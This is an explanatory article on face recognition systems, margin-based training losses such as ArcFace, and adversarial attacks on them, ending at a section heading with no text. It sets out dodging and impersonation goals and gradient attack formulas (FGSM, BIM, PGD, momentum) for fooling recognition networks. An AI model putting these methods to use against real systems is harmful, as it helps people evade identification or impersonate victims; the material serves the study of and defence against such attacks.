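# Attacks on face recognition systems and the robustness of margin-based losses such as ArcFace

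## How a face recognition system decides, and what an attacker wants

A face recognition system compares images of faces and decides whether they show the same person. Such systems unlock phones, approve bank payments, check travellers against their passport photographs at border gates, and help police search custody photographs for unknown suspects. Nearly all current systems use deep neural networks, which are sensitive to small, deliberately computed changes in the image. An attacker can turn a match into a non-match, or the reverse, with a pattern too faint for a person to notice or one printed on spectacle frames. Attackers also still use older tricks, such as holding somebody else's photograph up to the camera.

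Many of these networks owe their accuracy to margin-based losses such as ArcFace, which are training objectives that require a gap between the correct identity and all others. This gap could also make the networks harder to attack. To judge whether it does, we need to know what the system computes and where its decision boundary lies.

### From photograph to score

A detector, usually a neural network, locates the face and marks five landmarks: the eyes, the tip of the nose and the two corners of the mouth. Software then rotates, scales and shifts the picture until those points lie as close as possible to fixed positions in a template, and cuts out a small square, commonly 112 by 112 pixels. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, know of no deployed system that skips this alignment. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification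 systems adversarial attacks*, cite a rise in the FaceNet model's accuracy from 98.87% to 99.63% when alignment was added after detection, which removes about two thirds of the errors. *CipherFace* (2025) cites an estimate that detection accounts for up to 42% of a system's performance and alignment for another 6%.

The crop also limits an attacker. In one set of portraits that Parlayıcı and colleagues used, the aligned square covered 60.7% of the photograph, so changes to the remaining 39.3% never reached the recognition network. But an attacker can also target the detector, because the system can't compare a face it hasn't found.

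A second network turns the crop into an embedding, a list of numbers (usually 512) that the system scales to length one, so that each face is represented by a direction. Training moves embeddings of the same person towards a common direction and embeddings of different people apart. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026) describes how the system reduces a surveillance scene of about two million pixel values to 12,544 aligned pixels, then to 512 numbers, then to a single score.

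That score is normally the cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. Write f(x) for the embedding of image x. With both embeddings at length one,

s(x, y) = f(x) · f(y),

which equals 1 when the two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. Some authors use the squared distance between the embeddings instead. It equals 2 − 2s(x, y), so it carries the same information with the order reversed.

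The system declares a match when s(x, y) is at least τ, the threshold. The mathematics does not determine τ. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a talk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls it a setting that the system's owner uses to implement a policy. The values in use vary widely. *City Sentinel* (2026), a design for camera surveillance, compares ArcFace embeddings by cosine similarity and accepts a match above 0.35. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), a crowd-monitoring design that searches for missing people, also uses ArcFace and cosine similarity but requires 0.72. Its developers picked that value using 200 pairs of photographs. On those pairs, the system found 81% of the true matches, and 93% of the matches it reported were correct. Two hundred pairs are far too few to reveal an error that occurs once in ten thousand comparisons.

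The right threshold depends on the model, even when every threshold is chosen by the same procedure. *RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of attacks on face recognition, tuned a threshold for each of 15 models on the same public test set. Converted from squared distance to cosine, the thresholds run from 0.16 to 0.46. The public ArcFace model's threshold is 0.28, so it treats two faces as the same person if their embeddings are within about 73 degrees of each other.

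### What moving the threshold does

In an invented example, ten pairs of photographs that each show one person twice have similarity scores of 0.81, 0.74, 0.69, 0.66, 0.58, 0.55, 0.49, 0.44, 0.38 and 0.27. Ten pairs that show two strangers have scores of 0.41, 0.33, 0.29, 0.22, 0.18, 0.12, 0.07, 0.03, −0.02 and −0.06. At a threshold of 0.35, the system wrongly accepts one pair of strangers and wrongly rejects one genuine pair, so the false accept rate and the false reject rate are both 10%. If the threshold is lowered to 0.25, the system accepts every genuine pair but also three pairs of strangers. At 0.45, it rejects every pair of strangers but also three genuine pairs. Reducing both errors at once requires an embedding that better separates the two groups of scores.

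Real systems work at much lower false accept rates. Biometric Update reported in July 2023 that draft NIST guidance tightened the required rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. NIST's ongoing test of more than 350 algorithms uses 1 in a million as its default. Biometric Update reported in March 2026 that, at that rate, the algorithm ranked 112th on border photographs failed to match only 1.08% of genuine pairs.

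All these figures are for verification, or one-to-one comparison, in which the system checks a face against a single claimed identity. Identification compares a face with a whole gallery of stored faces. The UK government's guide *Police use of facial recognition* illustrates the difference with a phone that checks its owner and a police computer that checks an image against a list. Each extra face in the gallery adds another chance of a false match. The UK's Police National Database holds more than 19 million custody photographs. At a false accept rate of 1 in a million per comparison, one search of the whole database would produce 19 false matches on average.

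Identification also comes in a closed-set and an open-set form. A closed-set search assumes that the person is somewhere in the gallery, so the system can simply return the nearest entry. An open-set search allows for the person's absence, and the system then needs a threshold in order to return nobody. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), an evaluation of the Cognitec software behind the Police National Database, tested both situations on about 180,000 reference images. With no threshold, 3,510 of 3,513 searches for people in the gallery put the right person first. That is nearly perfect, and it reveals nothing about people who are not there, since without a threshold any candidate returned for them is a false one. The laboratory therefore ran 3,914 searches for absent people too, at several thresholds:

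| Threshold | Searches for absent people that returned a false match | People in the gallery whom the search found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 91.9% |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 97.4% |
| 0.80 | 2.7% | 99.0% |
| 0.75 | 13.1% | 99.5% |
| 0.70 | 32.6% | 99.8% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 correctly matches fewer than one more person in a hundred, but produces twelve times as many false matches. These figures are averages, and the false match rate differs widely between groups. At 0.80, it was 9.9% for Black women, 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for white women.

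The right threshold depends on who acts on the result. NIST recommends a threshold above zero for automated uses such as aircraft boarding and access control, where false matches must be rare and staff seldom intervene. For a police investigation after the event, a ranked list without a threshold can be enough, because an officer reviews the candidates. Live police cameras do apply a threshold, which POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, gives as 0.6 for some systems. POST also reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct. The other ten were errors, or 0.5% of the alerts. POST's false positive rate of 0.0003% makes sense only as a share of all the faces the cameras scanned.

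The choice of threshold can be disputed. An earlier review found that the police software wrongly matched women, Black people and people aged 40 and under more often than others. The National Police Chiefs' Council responded by ordering a higher threshold, as DESIblitz reported. Police forces complained that the more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that the forces lobbied successfully to use the biased version. Judging how hard a system is to fool therefore requires knowing its current threshold, which may have been chosen as much to manage workload as to provide security.

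### Dodging and impersonation

An attacker wants to push a score across the threshold, in one direction or the other. Let x′ be the altered image, r a stored photograph of the attacker and v a stored photograph of the chosen victim. Dodging succeeds when

s(x′, r) < τ,

and impersonation succeeds when

s(x′, v) ≥ τ.

People dodge to avoid triggering a watchlist alert, to obtain a second identity document under another name, or to keep a search engine from linking their holiday pictures to them. A phone thief or payment fraudster needs to impersonate someone else. If the gallery holds several photographs of the attacker, a dodge must bring the score below τ for every one of them. If the system returns a ranked list with no threshold, the attacker must push their own photograph off the list. The National Physical Laboratory assumed lists of up to 200 candidates in its evaluation.

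Raising the threshold τ makes dodging easier and impersonation harder. Suppose an attacker's ordinary photograph scores 0.55 against their own stored picture and 0.07 against the victim's. With τ at 0.35, the attacker must lower the first score by just over 0.20 to dodge recognition, or raise the second by 0.28 to impersonate the victim. If the system's owner raises τ to 0.45 to keep impostors out, dodging requires a drop of just over 0.10 and impersonation a rise of 0.38. Yang and colleagues describe impersonation as generally harder than dodging.

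An attack that achieves one of these goals does not necessarily achieve the other, as Parlayıcı and colleagues note, citing earlier work on attacks against unknown models. If the embeddings of attacker and victim are perpendicular, an image whose embedding lies midway between them has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to each. That is far above most of the thresholds quoted so far, so the system would match the image to both people. Morphing blends two faces into one photograph to produce this result. In the fraud Grother describes, an accomplice applies for a passport with the blended picture, and both people can then travel on it.

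### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the target network's architecture and parameters. They can therefore compute the gradient of the similarity score with respect to every pixel, which gives the direction in which to change each pixel and how strongly the score will respond. Attackers rarely have this access to a commercial product, but researchers study white-box attacks because they show how little an image must change to alter the system's decision when the attacker knows the whole network.

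A black-box attacker doesn't have the model's parameters but may be able to submit images and observe the response. Some systems return the similarity score, so the attacker can try small changes to an image and keep the ones that move the score in the desired direction. Other systems return only accept or reject. The attacker then can't tell whether a change moved the score unless the score crosses the threshold, so the search needs more queries. Each query takes time and may attract attention.

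An attacker can avoid most of the queries by computing the attack on a surrogate model, a network they own, and hoping that it also works on the target. Researchers call this transfer. Suitable surrogates are easy to find. Yang and colleagues downloaded public versions of FaceNet, SphereFace, CosFace and ArcFace for their benchmark. Kilany and Mahfouz also list a semi-white-box case, in which the attacker trains an image generator with access to the target and then produces attacks without further access.

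### Where an attack enters

An attacker can change how a face looks with makeup, a mask, a sticker or a pair of glasses. They can also hold up a photograph or a screen to the camera, or project light onto the skin. They can interfere with the sensor, for instance by using infrared light that a camera registers but bystanders cannot see. Software can also replace the camera's signal with a prepared video in the data stream. Some systems, such as those of certain passport offices, accept an image file from the user, which gives the attacker time to edit the picture.

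Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, draw the main line at the moment of capture: physical attacks happen before it and digital attacks after it. The distinction shows in the formulas. A digital attacker can alter every pixel,

x′ = x + δ,

where δ is the adversarial perturbation, a change computed to make the network err. To keep it inconspicuous, researchers impose a perturbation budget ε, the largest change they allow. Under the ℓ∞ norm the budget caps the change to each single pixel value. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 allows each of them to move by at most eight steps. The ℓ2 norm caps the overall size of the change instead, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and so permits large changes in a few places.

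A physical attacker controls only a patch of the scene, and the formula becomes

x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · p,

where the mask M is 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere, and p is the pattern on it. The pattern can be as loud as the attacker likes, but it has to survive printing, lighting, head movement and the camera.

Standards bodies sort attacks by their point of entry. A presentation attack shows the camera a false or altered face. The usual defense is a liveness check, which tests whether a live person is in front of the camera. An injection attack bypasses the camera. NIST's security glossary defines *injection attack* as supplying untrusted biometric information or media to a program or process, and its examples include a forged video of a user and a morphed image. The two types of attack need separate tests. ISO/IEC's proposed international standard, *Biometric data injection attack detection*,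 leaves presentation attacks to an existing standard, ISO/IEC 30107.

These labels overlap with "adversarial perturbation", which describes how the attacker made the image but doesn't specify how it reaches the system. Glasses with a computed pattern are a presentation attack, and Kilany and Mahfouz group eyeglasses with 3D masks and replayed videos. The same perturbation could also arrive in an uploaded file or an injected stream.

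### Counting successes

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that end in the wrong decision. Yang and colleagues test pairs of images, using same-person pairs for dodging and different-person pairs for impersonation, and count a success whenever the system misjudges a pair after the attack. This can include pairs that the system already misjudged before the attack, but they add little because all the models tested have a clean accuracy (accuracy on unattacked images) above 98%.

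An attack's success rate means little unless the budget is also reported. Parlayıcı and colleagues ran one standard transfer attack at several budgets, and its dodging rate climbed from 3.2% at 8/255 to 96.3% at 32/255. Yang and colleagues plot success against budget. They also search for the smallest budget at which the attack works on each image and report the median, called the median minimum perturbation. A larger median means a more robust model. Other studies report the number of queries or the cosine similarity itself, which shows how far an attack moved the score even when it fell short of the threshold. Products go through a different kind of test. The FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2024), the rules of an industry certification scheme, lists an impostor attack presentation accept rate separately from the ordinary false accept rate. The first measures how often a system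 accepts attackers who present somebody else's face, and the second how often it accepts strangers who present their own. A low rate for one doesn't guarantee a low rate for the other.

Published success rates also depend on how the face is detected, aligned and cropped before the network scores it, which readers seldom see. Parlayıcı and colleagues reviewed 13 methods, published from 2021 to 2026, for altering one's own photographs to avoid recognition. Among the methods whose evaluation they could read, only the oldest detected and aligned the face before scoring it. Most of the others fed the network the whole photograph or a rough box around the face. When the team passed the same altered photographs through a realistic detector and crop, the dodging rate of the standard transfer attack fell from 54.8% to 24.4%. The rate for a second attack, which concentrates its changes on the face,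 fell only from 92.9% to 86.0%.

Ten of the 13 methods also relied on the same four thresholds, nominally set for a false accept rate of 1%. The actual rate is roughly 1 to 2% on aligned crops but 2.3 to 5.4% on whole photographs, because shared backgrounds and framing make the network give strangers higher similarity scores. A threshold that is too low makes dodging look harder than it is and impersonation look easier. When Parlayıcı and colleagues rescored their own runs of two impersonation methods at thresholds that gave a true 1% rate, success fell from 30.2% to 14.1% for one and from 31.6% to 14.7% for the other.

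## How ArcFace and related losses train the embedding

Developers train a face recognition network on labelled photographs of thousands or millions of people, then use it to compare people outside that set. Training adjusts the network's parameters in small steps to lower a number called the loss. The choice of loss affects how tightly one person's embeddings cluster, how far apart different people's embeddings are, and therefore which threshold the system needs. ArcFace is one such loss, though people also use the name for networks trained with it.

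### Softmax and triplets

The simplest approach treats training as classification. The network turns a photograph into a vector z, and an extra layer at the end holds one weight vector W_j for each training identity j. The product W_j · z is that identity's score. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct identity y:

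L = −log [ exp(W_y · z) / Σ_j exp(W_j · z) ].

After training, developers throw the extra layer away and use z, scaled to length one, as the embedding.

This formula covers only people in the training set. *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) objected that developers could only hope the vector would work for new faces. *SphereFace* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2017) described the stricter requirement for new faces, which is that the two least similar photographs of one person should still be closer together than any photographs of two different people. Softmax requires only that the correct score be the highest, so a photograph can lie just inside its own region, close to a stranger's photograph across the border and far from others of the same person.

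The network can also lower the loss by making z longer without turning it towards the right identity, because each score equals ‖W_j‖ ‖z‖ cos θ_j, where θ_j is the angle between z and W_j. Suppose there are two identities with weight vectors of length one, and z lies 60° from the correct identity's vector and 70° from the other. The loss is 0.19 if z has length 10 and below 0.0001 if it has length 60, although the angles are the same. The deployed system compares only angles, so this reduction in loss does not improve recognition.

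FaceNet used a different loss, which works on the embeddings directly. It takes three photographs at a time: an anchor a, a positive p of the same person and a negative n of somebody else. The triplet loss penalises the network unless

‖f(a) − f(p)‖² + α < ‖f(a) − f(n)‖²,

where α is a margin that Schroff and colleagues set to 0.2. For embeddings of length one, this means that the cosine similarity of the matching pair must exceed that of the non-matching pair by more than 0.1.

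The triplet condition is close to what a system needs for unseen people, but there are too many triplets to train on them all. CASIA-WebFace, a small public training set by current standards, has 494,414 photographs of 10,575 people, which make more than ten trillion triplets. Most of them already satisfy the condition and contribute nothing to training. Choosing the hardest negatives can make training collapse, so that the network gives every face the same output. Schroff and colleagues therefore looked for "semi-hard" negatives, which are farther from the anchor than the positive is, but still within the margin. They trained on 100 to 200 million photographs for 1,000 to 2,000 hours.

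Liu and colleagues compared the losses by training the same 64-layer network on CASIA-WebFace with each one. On Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a benchmark of 6,000 pairs of web photographs, softmax reached 97.88% accuracy, the triplet loss 98.70% and their own margin-based loss 99.42%.

### Turning scores into angles

To close the length loophole, later losses fix both lengths. They scale every W_j to length one and every z to a constant length s (a different quantity from the similarity s(x, y)). The score of identity j becomes s · cos θ_j, and the loss depends only on angles:

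L = −log [ exp(s cos θ_y) / ( exp(s cos θ_y) + Σ_{j≠y} exp(s cos θ_j) ) ].

Each W_j now serves as a centre for one person's photographs on the sphere.

The constant s has to be fairly large. With s = 1 and 10,000 other identities at 90°, even an embedding that coincides with its own centre gets a loss of 8.2, because the scores of the others add up. *CosFace* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) derives a lower bound for s that rises with the number of identities. For 10,001 identities and a probability of 0.99 for an embedding at its own centre, the bound is about 13.8. Common settings are 30 and 64.

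Fixing the lengths alone can make the embedding less accurate. In *ArcFace*, Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018) trained the same 50-layer network with ordinary and with normalised softmax. Normalising lowered accuracy from 94.39% to 89.79% on a benchmark that pairs frontal with profile views, and from 92.33% to 88.72% on one that pairs photographs taken 30 years apart. This is probably because a large s lets the loss fall almost to zero while the angle to the correct centre is still wide.

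### Three places to put the margin

Margin-based losses lower the correct identity's score during training, so the network has to bring the embedding closer to that identity's centre to reach the same loss. The three best-known versions differ only in how they alter cos θ_y, and none of them changes the other identities' scores.

SphereFace multiplies the angle and uses cos(mθ_y). With m = 4, a photograph 20° from its centre counts as if it were 80° away. This formula fails beyond 45°, where cos(4θ) starts to rise again and would reward the network for moving the photograph away. Liu and colleagues therefore replaced it with a function built from pieces,

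ψ(θ) = (−1)^k cos(mθ) − 2k, for θ between kπ/m and (k+1)π/m,

which falls all the way from 0° to 180°. It was still hard to train. In practice they mixed it with the ordinary cosine and gradually reduced the cosine's share. According to Wang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Additive Margin Softmax for Face Verification*, the final mixture behaved roughly like m = 1.5. The original team later acknowledged the severe instability, and Liu, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *SphereFace Revived*, proposed a steadier version called SphereFace-R.

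CosFace subtracts the margin m from the cosine, giving cos θ_y − m, usually with m = 0.35. Two teams published this formula in the same month, one as the large margin cosine loss (LMCL) and the other as additive margin softmax (AM-Softmax). It needs no piecewise definition and no gradual mixing with the ordinary softmax loss.

ArcFace adds the margin to the angle:

L = −log [ exp(s cos(θ_y + m)) / ( exp(s cos(θ_y + m)) + Σ_{j≠y} exp(s cos θ_j) ) ].

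Deng and colleagues used s = 64 and m = 0.5 radians, or 28.6°. The change takes a few lines of code, which compute the angle from the cosine, add m, take the cosine again and multiply by s.

With two identities, an image of person 1 meets the requirement if its altered score for person 1 is at least as high as its score for person 2. Applying the same rule to images of person 2 leaves a strip between the two decision boundaries where no training image of either person should lie. The last two columns give the width of this strip, measured along the arc between the centres, when the centres are 90° and 60° apart.

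| Loss | Boundary for person 1 | Strip at 90° | Strip at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | ‖W₁‖ cos θ₁ = ‖W₂‖ cos θ₂ | none | none |
| Normalised softmax | cos θ₁ = cos θ₂ | 0° | 0° |
| SphereFace, m = 1.35 | cos(mθ₁) = cos θ₂ | 13.4° | 8.9° |
| CosFace, m = 0.35 | cos θ₁ − m = cos θ₂ | 28.7° | 41.0° |
| ArcFace, m = 0.5 | cos(θ₁ + m) = cos θ₂ | 28.6° | 28.6° |

The strip SphereFace leaves between two identities narrows as their centres get closer, so people who look alike get the least separation. CosFace's strip widens as the centres get closer, because the cosine changes slowly at small angles and an embedding must move farther to change it by the same 0.35. ArcFace keeps the strip's width constant, which Deng and colleagues claim as its geometric advantage.

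### A worked example

If s = 64, consider a training photograph that lies 60° from the correct centre and 90° from each of 10,000 other centres. Each of the other centres has a score of 64 · cos 90° = 0 and contributes exp(0) = 1 to the sum, so together they contribute 10,000. Without a margin, the correct identity's score is 64 · cos 60° = 32, and the loss is log(1 + 10,000 · exp(−32)), or about 10⁻¹⁰.

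CosFace lowers the correct score to 64 · (0.5 − 0.35) = 9.6. ArcFace increases the angle to 88.6°, which lowers the score to 1.5. The table also gives the slope of the loss per radian of θ_y, which determines how strongly a training step pulls the embedding towards its centre.

| Loss | Score of correct identity | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 32.0 | 0.0000000001 | 0.000000007 |
| CosFace, m = 0.35 | 9.6 | 0.52 | 22 |
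| ArcFace, m = 0.5 | 1.5 | 7.7 | 64 |

Without a margin, training practically stops adjusting this photograph's embedding at 60°, even though that angle is a poor fit. CosFace and ArcFace continue to reduce the angle, but their effect fades as it shrinks. At 45° the ArcFace loss is only about 0.00015, and further training has almost no effect on the angle.

The example also shows that meeting the two-person requirement does not guarantee a low loss. The photograph meets ArcFace's requirement, since 60° plus 28.6° is less than 90°, but its loss is 7.7 because the 10,000 wrong identities together outweigh the correct one. In *ExpFace*, Zheng (2025) calculates the angle at which the correct identity gets exactly half the probability. For the numbers used here, that angle is 82° without a margin, 60° with CosFace and 53° with ArcFace. How small the angle must be therefore depends on s and the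 number of identities as well as on m. In *Real Additive Margin Softmax for Speaker Verification*, Li, Nai and Wang (2021) examined the CosFace formula in voice recognition and concluded that it does not perform true max-margin training, despite its name.

### What the margin gained, and later losses

The gain from margin-based losses was large on small training sets. Wang and colleagues trained the same 20-layer network on CASIA-WebFace with different losses and tested it on MegaFace, a benchmark that requires finding the right person among a million distractors. The network ranked the right person first in 45.26% of searches with softmax and 72.47% with AM-Softmax. Part of the gap reflects a weak baseline, since softmax with heavy dropout, a standard guard against overfitting, reached 57.32%.

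The difference between softmax and ArcFace shrinks with more data and a larger network. *MagFace* (Meng, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) reports results for a 100-layer network trained on 5.8 million photographs. On LFW, softmax scored 99.70% and ArcFace 99.81%, or about 18 and 11 wrong pairs out of 6,000. Differences were somewhat larger on harder benchmarks, but still under one percentage point.

The same team proposed MagFace, a loss that varies the margin with image quality. ArcFace applies one margin to every photograph, so a blurred picture may end up near the centre and a sharp one near the edge. MagFace gives a larger margin to embeddings that are longer before scaling, a length the other losses discard, and an extra term in the loss rewards length. Clear photographs get long embeddings close to the centre and poor ones get short embeddings farther out, so the length also serves as a quality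 score. On LFW, MagFace reached 99.83%, classifying one more pair correctly than ArcFace.

Zheng's ExpFace addresses mislabelled photographs, which are common in training sets collected automatically from the web. A picture filed under the wrong name tends to stay far from that name's centre, and ArcFace keeps pulling it there with nearly its full margin. ExpFace replaces cos θ_y with

cos( π (θ_y / π)^m ), with m = 0.7.

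At 60°, this adds 23° to the angle, nearly as much as ArcFace does. At 150°, it adds only 8°, so the loss puts less emphasis on photographs that are probably wrong.

Zheng also points out that cos(θ + m) starts to rise again once θ + m passes 180°. With m = 0.5, that happens when θ is about 151°, and beyond that angle ArcFace pushes a photograph away from its own centre. This rules out much larger margins, but it should seldom matter at the usual setting, because Deng and colleagues found that angles start near 90° and end near 30°.

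Zheng's results show that the exact formula now makes little difference. Zheng tested each network on IJB-C, a benchmark of photographs and video frames of 3,531 people, and measured the share of genuine pairs it accepted at a false accept rate of 1 in 10,000. With CASIA-WebFace as the training set, ExpFace accepted 82.08% and ArcFace 79.96%. With one larger training set, ExpFace accepted 96.69% and ArcFace 96.66%; with another, ExpFace accepted 96.91% and ArcFace 96.95%.

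Researchers are still looking for alternatives, and *Alpha Divergence Losses for Biometric Verification* (2025) obtains a similar effect without altering the correct identity's score. The older formulas remain standard, however. *FunFace* (2026) calls SphereFace, CosFace and ArcFace the most common fixed-margin losses, and *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) builds its method for reducing demographic bias on ArcFace.

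### How accurate recognition has become

In 2018, Deng and colleagues reported 99.83% on LFW for their best ArcFace network, compared with 97.27% for individual people. On IJB-C, the network accepted 95.6% of genuine pairs at a false accept rate of 1 in 10,000. On MegaFace, it put the right person first in 81.03% of searches. After they checked MegaFace by hand and removed wrong labels, the figure rose to 98.35%, so most of the apparent errors had come from the benchmark's labels. Zheng's 2025 ArcFace network, which used the same loss with half as many layers and a newer training set, reached 96.95% on IJB-C.

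NIST evaluates commercial systems on photographs from custody, visa applications and border crossings. In February 2023, Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reported that an algorithm from the French company Idemia matched 99.88% of faces in a test with 12 million custody photographs. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reported that NEC's algorithm missed 0.15% of the people it should have found in an open-set search, at a threshold where one in a thousand searches for people not in the database returned a false match.

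In the most recent announcement, the same French group, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), stated in August that its algorithm had performed best in NIST's latest identification benchmark. Margins alone do not explain the accuracy of these leading systems. After talking to developers, NIST (2020) attributed the gains to deep convolutional networks, without singling out a loss.

### What the margin leaves out

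For each training photograph, ArcFace penalises the network unless the angle between the photograph's embedding and the person's own centre, plus 28.6°, is smaller than the angle to every other training identity's centre. The penalty does not guarantee that the trained network will meet this condition.

For people the network has not seen, ArcFace's margin mostly makes each person's cluster of embeddings tighter and hardly moves the clusters apart. Deng and colleagues measured the average angle between a photograph's embedding and the centre of the same person's embeddings. Replacing normalised softmax with ArcFace reduced this angle from 50.5° to 38.5° on the training set, and from 34.0° to 28.1° on LFW, which contains only unseen people. The average angle from one person's centre to the nearest other person's centre grew from 59.2° to 65.8° on the training set, but only from 65.6° to 66.6°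 on LFW.

The margin applies only during training. Developers then discard the centres along with the final layer, and the system checks the cosine similarity of two embeddings against a threshold. Two photographs that each lie 35° from their person's centre can be as much as 70° apart. The public ArcFace model's threshold corresponds to about 73°, so a dodging attack on a pair that far apart would need to widen the angle by little more than 3°, however large the margin was.

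The loss also doesn't measure how the network responds to altered images. It contains the embedding f(x) of each training photograph x but not f(x + δ), the embedding after a small change δ to the pixels. Two networks could place every training photograph identically, and so have the same loss, while the same faint change moved the embedding by 1° in one and by 60° in the other. Wang and colleagues call the CosFace loss "more robust" than normalised softmax because a small perturbation near the boundary is less likely to change the decision. Their argument concerns shifts in the cosine and doesn't limit how far changing each pixel by a few intensity levels can shift that cosine. Any such limit would have to come from the trained network itself, where it would need to be measured, or from a different training procedure such as adversarial training, which includes altered images in the loss.

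## Digital attacks by someone who has the model

An attacker who has a network's parameters can calculate how each pixel affects the embedding and use this to choose how to alter the image. Changing each colour value by about two levels out of 255, which is too little to see, is often enough to mislead the public ArcFace network. The attack works because a face crop contains so many pixels that small changes add up, an effect that is clearest with a linear score.

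### Why small changes add up

Suppose a system computes the score w · x, where x contains the 37,632 colour values of a face crop (112 × 112 pixels with three colours each) and w contains one weight for each value. The attacker may change every value by at most ε. The score rises most if they add ε wherever the weight is positive and subtract ε wherever it is negative, so that every change raises the score. With n values and weights of average size m, the total rise is εmn. Changes of the same size with random signs mostly cancel, and typically shift the score by around εm√n. The attacker's changes therefore shift the score about √n times as much, which for a face crop is 194 times if the weights are equal in size and about 155 times if they follow a bell curve.

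To put numbers on this, let w have length one and equal-sized weights, and let the colour values run from 0 to 1. Changing every value by 1/255, a single intensity level, raises the score by 0.76 if the signs follow the weights. With random signs, the score typically moves by 0.004. A textbook, *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), gives the exact change that reverses a linear score:

x′ = x − 2 (w · x) sign(w) / ‖w‖₁,

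where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' sizes, here 194. Turning a score of 0.38 into −0.38 takes a change of 0.0039 in each value, which is again one intensity level.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed that neural networks are vulnerable for the same reason. They argued that networks are too linear because developers choose almost linear components, which are easier to train. Earlier explanations had blamed the networks' extreme non-linearity. In one test, a plain linear classifier told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Changing each pixel by a quarter of its full range, with signs taken from the weights, raised the error rate to 99%. Those images have only 784 pixels, so aligning the changes multiplies their combined effect by at most 28, and each change has to be larger than in a face crop.

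*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) presents evidence against the linear explanation. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the space of possible images into regions and compute an exactly linear function within each. The paper reports that an image and its attacked copy usually lie in different regions, and that the path between them crosses more boundaries than a path in a random direction. It concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption. That seems too strong, because a function made of many short linear pieces can still rise fairly steadily along a path. But the finding is a good reason to distrust a gradient that the attacker computes only once, at the starting point.

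Faint random noise has little effect, but heavier damage to an image can have a large one. Goswami, Ratha and colleagues (2018), in *Unravelling Robustness of Deep Learning based Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks*, damaged half the photographs in a test set without computing anything from the network. Black grid lines one pixel wide cut the share of genuine pairs that the VGG-Face network accepted from 54.3% to 3.2%, at a false accept rate of 1%. Flipping high-order bits in some pixels, which changes a value by 32 to 128 levels, cut the share to 1.3%. This damage is easy to see, whereas an attacker who uses the gradient can get a comparable effect from a change that people miss.

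### The attack as an optimisation

A face recognition network has no fixed weight vector for each person it may meet, so the attacker works with distances between embeddings. Write D(x, y) for the squared distance ‖f(x) − f(y)‖². Yang and colleagues express dodging as

maximise D(x + δ, r) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

and impersonation as

minimise D(x + δ, v) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where r and v are again the stored photographs of the attacker and the victim, and the norm is ℓ∞ or ℓ2. Because D equals 2 − 2s, increasing the distance lowers the cosine similarity.

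The gradient of D with respect to the pixels now takes the place of w. The attacker computes it by backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, but changes the image and keeps the network's parameters fixed. An attack on an embedding needs only a photograph of the victim, who need not have appeared in the training data, whereas an attack on an ordinary image classifier has to target one of the classes the classifier was trained on.

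### One step, many steps and momentum

Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. For dodging, it is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇D(x, r)),

so every colour value moves by the full budget in whichever direction increases the distance. For a linear score, no other change within an ℓ∞ budget does better. For a real network, the gradient changes along the way, and the single step can overshoot or head in a poor direction.

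The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

x_{t+1} = clip( x_t + α · sign(∇D(x_t, r)) ).

If a value has moved more than the budget, ε, from the original, the clip operation sets it back to a distance of ε. Yang and colleagues took 20 steps of 7.5% of the budget each, for a total of one and a half times the budget, which leaves some room to reverse early moves that turn out to be wrong.

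Projected gradient descent (PGD) usually differs from BIM only in starting from a random point within the budget. The random start matters when the attacker's only reference is the photograph they are altering. The distance D(x, x) is zero, its minimum, so its gradient is also zero and gives no direction to follow. A small random change solves the problem. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes runs from 100,000 random starting points around each test image. The final loss values were so similar that the paper treats PGD as a stand-in for every attack that relies on gradients alone, though it infers this from experiments and does not prove it. On faces, Yang and colleagues found that PGD and BIM performed about equally well, and reported only BIM.

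*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) introduced a running total of past gradients:

g_{t+1} = μ · g_t + ∇D(x_t, r) / ‖∇D(x_t, r)‖₁.

The attack then steps along the sign of g instead of the sign of the latest gradient, so one unusual gradient can't reverse its direction. The paper compares computing a perturbation to training a model, because a perturbation can overfit one network and fail on others, much as a model can overfit its training data. Momentum therefore mainly helps perturbations transfer to other networks, and an attacker who already has the target network gains little from it.

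### The smallest change that works

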